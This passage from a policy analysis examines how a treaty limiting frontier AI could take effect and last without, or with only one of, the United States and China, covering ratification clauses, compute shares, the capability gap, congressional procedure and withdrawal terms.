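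| Biological Weapons Convention | Three named states and 19 others | 3.0 | United States an original party; China joined in 1984 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 | Both signed; neither has ratified |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | 1.3 | United States an original party; China joined in 1991 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialised countries' emissions | 6.9 | United States never ratified; China did in 2002, with no target |
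| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of global emissions | 0.5 | Both joined in 2016; the United States has since left |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 4.3 | Both joined days before it took effect |
| Ottawa Convention | Any 40 states | 1.2 | Neither joined |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 states | 3.3 | Neither joined |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Five ratifications, including three Council members | Not in force after 2 | United States signed only; China has not signed |

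The three treaties with short lists of required states took between two months and three years to enter into force, no longer than many treaties that did not require particular states to ratify. But negotiators choose the entry-into-force rule after learning which states are willing to join. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already agreed on the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty when they made their own ratifications a condition. The negotiators of the nuclear weapons ban had no reason to name the nuclear-armed states, which were not going to join. The test ban took effect quickly and the weapons ban failed to attract the major powers, but the entry-into-force rules may not have caused either result.

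Listed-state clauses may also look worse than they are because of when negotiators choose them. In the undergraduate paper *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) compared 74 treaties and argued that negotiators set stricter rules where they fear free riders most. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties required particular states or groups of states to ratify. If negotiators use strict rules for harder problems, treaties with those rules will often be slow to take effect even when the rules help.

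The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's negotiators put India on the list of states that must ratify before the treaty enters into force, over India's objections. But India and most of the other listed states that have not ratified also had objections that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not have removed. The clause therefore probably caused few of the refusals, but it made them enough to keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone else. If any 65 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have been in force long ago without those states.

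### Evidence that would separate the two answers

A state's response to a concession is one clue to whether it is bargaining or refusing. If it asks for a specific concession and ratifies soon after getting it, as Russia did over Kyoto, it was open to a bargain. If it gets what it asked for and raises a new objection, it probably never wanted the treaty. But a state that ratifies after a concession might have done so without it.

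When a treaty can take effect without a state's ratification, that state's absence is weak evidence that it rejects the treaty. In the two-power game, a power with a cost of 10 stays out of a treaty that binds the first ratifier at once, just as a power with a cost of 15 does. Their choices differ only under a clause that protects both from being bound alone, because the power with the lower cost can then ratify safely. China already has that protection under the test ban, so its failure to ratify must have another cause, such as bargaining, the political disadvantage of going first or opposition to the ban. An American offer to deposit both ratifications on the same day would help to rule out the concern about going first.

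A state's conduct before ratification can also help show whether it is willing to join. *Before Ratification* argues that a state which expects to benefit from a treaty may change its policies early to make other countries more likely to ratify. If the United States limited its own training runs and invited China to match them, that would be stronger evidence of willingness than a speech. Lobbying third countries not to join would suggest unwillingness.

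Drafters could also put an expiry date on the two-power clause. If one of the two countries ratified soon after losing its veto, that would suggest the veto had been keeping it out. If it still didn't ratify, that would prove little, because it might now be free-riding.

A new laboratory experiment could test the question more directly. Researchers could randomly assign a rule to each group, give some players costs too high for the agreement to be worthwhile, and let everyone bargain over payments. Because they would know each player's true cost, they could count how often players who would gain from the agreement held out anyway, and check whether a veto made this more common.

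## What would a treaty without one of the two powers achieve?

Letting a treaty start without the United States or China helps only if the treaty does some good without that country. Limits on frontier AI in one country might reduce the danger, or they might just leave the other to build the most advanced systems. American companies are ahead and have most of the chips, so a treaty without the United States would not cover the most capable models. A treaty with the United States but without China would slow the leading developers at once, but the benefit might last only until Chinese companies caught up.

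### Who has the computing power

The research group Epoch AI has used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. On these figures, a treaty that every country except China joined would cover about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute, while one that every country except the United States joined would cover about 28 per cent.

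China's share is lower when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70 per cent. This count excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimated that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so adding the median estimate would raise China's share to 8 or 9 per cent.

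China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11 per cent when measured by the chips' electrical power, probably because China's chips are less efficient. Data on large Chinese computing clusters are also incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds. All these estimates are below the 15 per cent in The Korea Times' rough figures.

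### How far behind China's models are

Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to American ones with a small share of the chips. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of model capability. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model last scored at or below that level. In data that run to about the start of 2026, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier over that period was American.

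CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It used 16 sets of tests, some unpublished, in five fields, and estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved and how hard they were. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. On a well-known public set of science questions, the model scored 90 per cent, close to the 96 per cent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

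Other estimates of the gap differ because they measure something else. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares scores on one set of tests, LiveBench, where DeepSeek had 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A few points can take many months of work to gain if the remaining questions are the hardest. On a different index in late November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

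Even analysts who measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months have to choose what to compare, because companies release models at irregular intervals and their scores rarely match. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a Chinese model can be compared with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. Tests of released models also miss any that companies are still keeping private.

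Politicians' estimates vary more. President Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in September, without giving a method. David Sacks put it at six to nine months, and a few weeks later called the Chinese model GLM-5.2 "as good as" the American models then available, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

Seven months is a reasonable working figure, but its frequent appearance is weaker confirmation than it seems, because some sources repeat an existing estimate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), for example, takes it from Epoch AI.

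### How much time the United States could buy alone

If Chinese models were seven months behind when American developers stopped training new ones, Chinese developers who kept their pace would catch up in seven months. That is close to Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence, so catching up would not necessarily mean immediate catastrophe.

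If the United States slows down without stopping, China takes longer to catch up. The table assumes a seven-month U.S. lead and shows each country's pace relative to its pace before the treaty.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until China draws level | Delay to the world's best models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Unchanged | 7 | 7 months |
| Halved | Unchanged | 14 | 7 months |
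| Stopped | Halved | 14 | 14 months |
| Halved | Cut by a quarter | 28 | 14 months |
| Halved | Halved | Never | Half a month for each month that passes |

Unless China also slows down, American restraint can delay the world's best models by at most seven months, however the United States spreads out the delay. After that, China's models would be the best, and American restraint would not delay them. If Trump were right that the United States leads by at least a year, the maximum delay would also be at least a year.

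A cap on training compute would probably slow developers rather than stop them, because, as Finke points out, better data and methods would still improve their models. The compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year, according to Scher and colleagues, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If training runs grow in line with chip sales, the combined effect is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute each year. A cap at the size of today's largest runs would remove the growth in compute and leave the United States progressing at about 55 per cent of its former pace. China would then draw level in about 15 months. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower cap and also restricts research, so it would come closer to stopping progress completely.

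On the same assumptions, a one-time halving of the size of American training runs would set developers back by only about four months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

The terms for leaving the treaty have to fit these periods. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice. If only the United States stopped training, and it gave notice on the first day, China could catch up five months before the notice expired. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A party that saw an outsider start to build one could then leave in time.

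### What would keep China behind

Chinese companies would not necessarily keep their pace if American ones slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present gap matters less than what it would become. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what those developers get from the United States, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

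ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work. It compares these developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. If American companies held each new model for another six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it. Delaying releases might therefore reduce the American lead only slightly.

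A complete stop in American training would work differently. Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale until they matched them. They might reach that level almost as soon as they would have without the stop, and slow down only afterwards, when no one was ahead of them to learn from.

Chips are a more lasting constraint. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but says the extra electricity cannot make up for its lack of advanced chips. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had allegedly postponed releases after Washington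 tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. The site said the gap could reach nine months if American companies also made distillation harder.

But Washington could weaken this constraint by selling more chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

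The United States could also keep buying chips during a pause to run existing models, which would let it train on a larger scale if the treaty collapsed. If it stopped adding chips, its lead would shrink slowly. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, according to Epoch AI's figures on where compute is located. If the US stock stayed the same and China's doubled every nine months, as fast as new capacity is growing worldwide, China would need about 26 months to catch up. China's chip shortage makes such rapid growth unlikely.

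### Which obligations keep their value

As in a treaty among middle powers, training caps lose the most value when a power stays outside, while tests and incident reports remain useful for each model they cover. For example, if American companies must fix a flaw before release, their users are safer whatever China does.

| Obligation | China stays outside | The United States stays outside |
|---|---|---|
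| Training caps | Delay the frontier for months, then leave it to China | Leave the frontier untouched |
| Safety tests before release | Cover the most capable models at little cost to the American lead | Cover Chinese models, and American ones where parties require tests |
| Incident reports | Cover most frontier developers | Cover Chinese developers and failures of American models in other countries |
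| Export rules for chips | Become more useful, by slowing China | Have little effect, since American companies design most of the chips |

A treaty that China joined without the United States would still have some value. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Testing them for safety would protect users far beyond China, even though more capable American models would remain outside the treaty.

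Export rules may be more valuable if China stays out of the treaty, because they are meant to slow a country that has accepted no limits. They also give smaller countries a way to contribute. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If Malaysia joined the treaty and inspected these shipments, it could help lengthen the American lead even though it has no frontier developer.

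Beijing objects to American export controls, so building a treaty around them could make China less willing to join. A promise to relax the controls once China accepted the same limits and inspections as the treaty's members would give it a reason to reconsider.

### A signal to the rival or a gift

Supporters of early restraint hope the other power will follow. If the United States limited its own companies first, China could no longer say that Washington wanted safety rules only for others. Opponents think China would use the time to catch up.

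The closest thing to a test in AI came in June 2026. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when GLM-5.2 appeared and matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. The delay seems to have helped GLM-5.2's Chinese developer, which gained attention and customers while better American models were waiting for approval. But the company must have begun work on its model before the debate, and Washington was delaying a release rather than limiting development. By late November American models were well ahead again on the index that Tom's Hardware cites, though its compilers had since changed their methods and the new chip-rental rules had taken effect.

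Neither government has yet limited frontier training, so the better evidence comes from past restraint on weapons. When one side has held back, the other has sometimes quickly done the same. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. However, the Soviet Union was close to collapse and had its own reasons to bring such weapons under control.

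The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States has never made the same promise. China went on testing nuclear weapons for almost four years after the last American test. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites. That December China voted against a UN resolution calling on all states to do the same. One power's restraint did not persuade the other to follow quickly in any of these cases, but the power holding back gave up little enough that it could continue alone.

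Stopping frontier training would be a much greater sacrifice, and American politicians may never think their lead is large enough to risk. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is largely fear of losing to China, which better test results do little to reduce.

A short pause with a fixed end would be an easier way to find out how China responds. If American developers stopped for three months, they would keep about four months of a seven-month lead even if China carried on at full speed. Washington could offer to extend the pause on the condition that Beijing announce a matching one and let inspectors check it.

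## Can Washington and Beijing ratify, and would they stay?

Requiring the United States and China to ratify a treaty before it takes effect is useful only if both governments can get it approved at home and then keep to it. An American president may need the votes of 67 senators to join a treaty but can usually leave one without anyone else's approval. China's leaders face no comparable obstacle to joining or leaving.

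### Three ways for the United States to consent

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have approved it, which means 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate can attach conditions, and the president can still decide not to ratify.

The president can instead ask Congress to approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law. Such a congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in each house, although most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Presidents use this route mainly for trade deals, but Congress also approved a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers this way in 1972.

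An executive agreement made on the president's own authority needs no vote in Congress. President Obama relied partly on that authority to join the Paris Agreement. However, a 1961 arms control law bars the president from obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is debatable whether that law covers a cap on commercial AI training.

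Joining an agreement does not by itself give a president the power to restrict private companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and that the president cannot give them that force by order. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that opened American companies to its inspectors until October 1998.

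A treaty capping AI training would probably also need a law to impose the cap, so the House of Representatives would have to pass that law in addition to two-thirds of the Senate approving the treaty. A congressional-executive agreement looks more practical, because one law could approve the agreement and impose the cap. But some Republicans would object to bypassing the two-thirds rule. A bill introduced in January 2026, with 23 Republican co-sponsors, would require the Senate's consent before the United States entered or re-entered any climate agreement, according to AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026).

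An executive agreement could carry lighter duties. In 2023 President Biden used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to order companies to report very large training runs. A president could probably promise China similar reports or incident warnings without a new vote in Congress. But President Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, so such a promise may last only while the president who made it is in office.

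### The Senate's record

| Treaty | Year of Senate vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1992 | 93 | 6 |
| START II | 1996 | 87 | 4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74 | 26 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48 | 51 |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2003 | 95 | 0 |
| New START | 2010 | 71 | 26 |

The last major arms control treaty the Senate approved was New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Thirteen Republicans voted for it after Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons laboratories and factories. Obama also signed a treaty on the conventional arms trade in 2013, but the Senate never voted on it and Trump renounced it in 2019.

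The Senate can still approve treaties that restrict American industry. In 2022 it voted 69 to 27 for an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down certain refrigerants, with about twenty Republicans in favour. Congress had ordered much the same phase-down in a domestic law two years earlier, and American manufacturers supported the amendment. Supporters of an AI treaty could also seek a domestic law first, but many members of Congress would refuse to limit American companies before China had agreed to limit its own.

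### After the November 2026 elections

From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44 (CBS News, 2026). The Democratic total includes two independents who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026). If every Democrat supported an AI treaty and all 100 senators voted, it would need 11 Republican votes, a quarter of the party's senators. New START won a third of the Republicans who voted. A treaty negotiated by Trump might do better, since Republicans would be supporting their own president.

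A congressional-executive agreement would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes, but Trump could veto the bill. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists the veto, the 60-vote rule and divisions among Democrats as the main limits on AI legislation in the new Congress. Trump also decides whether to send a treaty to the Senate, so neither route is realistic without his support until January 2029.

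Neither house of Congress appears to have voted on an AI treaty, though some members have asked for one. In September 2026, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would ban superintelligence and require the government to pursue international agreements against it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also quotes Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, calling for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

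Other members of both parties have put more weight on staying ahead. In November 2025 the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Tom Cotton introduced a resolution on preserving American "dominance" in AI (Senator Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). A senator could support that resolution and also a verified limit on both countries, but it would be unwise to count all 56 Democrats as votes for such a limit.

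Public concern may move some senators. In an NBC exit poll, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than AI.

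### China's route

China's cabinet, the State Council, concludes treaties with other countries. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the foreign ministry and any other department concerned submit a signed treaty to the State Council for review. The State Council can approve lesser agreements itself. It sends important treaties, including those that conflict with existing Chinese law or require ratification by their own terms, to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The Standing Committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. If it approves, China's president ratifies the treaty and the foreign ministry deposits the instrument of ratification.

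The Standing Committee decides by simple majority and very rarely rejects a government proposal, because the Communist Party's leaders settle the matter beforehand. Those leaders could also restrict companies quickly, since Chinese developers already need regulators' approval before offering most chatbots to the public.

The Standing Committee can approve a treaty quickly. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 the committee had approved the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, less than four months after China signed it, and that China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it. China's leaders had good reason to hurry, since China had proposed the organisation and will host it. The Standing Committee approved the Paris Agreement on the same day in September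 2016 that Xi handed over China's instrument of ratification.

But China has not ratified the nuclear test ban treaty in thirty years, even though the same procedure applies. An easy procedure does not make leaders willing to ratify, but it does make delay stronger evidence that they are unwilling. Suppose, using invented figures, that observers first think a Chinese leadership and an American president are each 50 per cent likely to want a treaty. If they want it, China has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within two years and the United States 30 per cent. After two years without a ratification, observers should put the chance that China's leaders want the treaty at about 5 per cent. The chance for the American president would still be about 41 per cent, because the Senate could easily be the cause of the delay.

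The calculation assumes that leaders who want a treaty ratify as soon as they can. China's leaders may instead wait for Washington, as they did in 1997 with the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though they already had approval for it. Their delay would reflect their expectations of the United States more than their opinion of the treaty.

### How presidents leave treaties

The Constitution sets out how the United States joins treaties but not how it leaves them. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without Congress's approval, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from members of Congress without deciding who held the power to do so. Later presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without Congress's approval. In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a new law, and it could protect an AI treaty in the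 same way. But such a law may not stop a president, since the first Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a 2019 law required.

In China, the Standing Committee that approves treaties also decides whether to abandon them, so the party's leaders could leave one as easily as they joined it.

### Two nuclear treaties that ended

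The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so no inspector could settle the dispute. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019, left in August and tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned about two weeks later.

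The United States' official reason for leaving the INF Treaty was Russia's missile, but American officials also worried about China, which had never joined. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would break the treaty if China belonged to it. A limit on AI that covered only the United States and China could fail in the same way if a third country developed AI nearly as capable as the most advanced systems.

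New START ended without either party withdrawing. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. In 2020 the first Trump administration held out for a wider deal that would include China, which refused to join the talks. Biden and Putin agreed on the full extension in early 2021, and Biden did not need another Senate vote. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of not complying, but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired in February 2026 with no binding replacement. A fixed term gives each essential party a second chance to block a treaty, because any of them can end it by refusing to renew it.

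### How much notice to require

Finke studied eight comparable agreements or sets of agreements and found no clause defining when a treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. Most set terms for early withdrawal. He proposes that limits on AI last five years while a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. The parties could then extend the limits by two years or let them end. During the first five years, a party could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice.

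Finke set the notice period for withdrawal at four months so that parties could leave before an outsider finished building a frontier data centre. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have joined, and the outsider already has enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. He assumes that amount is about what one American data centre contributes to a frontier run today. He based the four months on the fastest construction so far, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre would take 12 months to build. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. Finke adds that monitoring chips outside the treaty might make such a short period unnecessary, and that faster construction could make even four months too long.

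If the danger is the departing country, a longer notice period is better because it gives the remaining parties more time to prepare. Drafters could require 12 months' notice in general and four months' when inspectors confirm that an outsider is building. They should also require a government that cancels its notice to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, and in 2003 claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

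Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider could build frontier AI. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That precedent gives him limited support, because the treaty let any party end it after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so. Omitting the right would not necessarily keep a government in an AI treaty. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state can sometimes leave after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's chance of overtaking the parties might qualify. Without a lawful way out, a government may also cheat or refuse to join.

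### Exit under each of the four designs

A two-power clause protects each country from being bound alone when the treaty takes effect, but not afterwards. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the United States left, China could still be bound until its own notice of withdrawal ran out. Drafters could fix this by letting the second power leave on the same date as the first. That would make ratifying safer, but it would also let either country end the limits for both. If each country independently had a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, there would be about a 35 per cent chance that both were still members after five years.

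A treaty that binds early ratifiers immediately is the least vulnerable to one country leaving. The Paris Agreement is still in force without the United States. An easy exit also makes it less risky for a middle power to join before its larger neighbours, but parties that can leave quickly have less reason to pay for inspectors.

A bilateral agreement is the most fragile of the four because it ends when either party leaves, as the INF Treaty did. Any other states that had joined the incident-warning system by then could keep it running among themselves, unless the agreement made the system depend on both founders.

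A reciprocal condition lets drafters decide in advance how much of the treaty a departure will undo. Under the model clause, if the United States or China left, the training limits would lapse for both at once, while reports and incident warnings would continue among the remaining members. But the limits would last only as long as the less committed of the two governments stayed. Companies in both countries could spend the notice period buying chips and preparing their next training runs, unless the treaty also restricted those preparations until the period ended.
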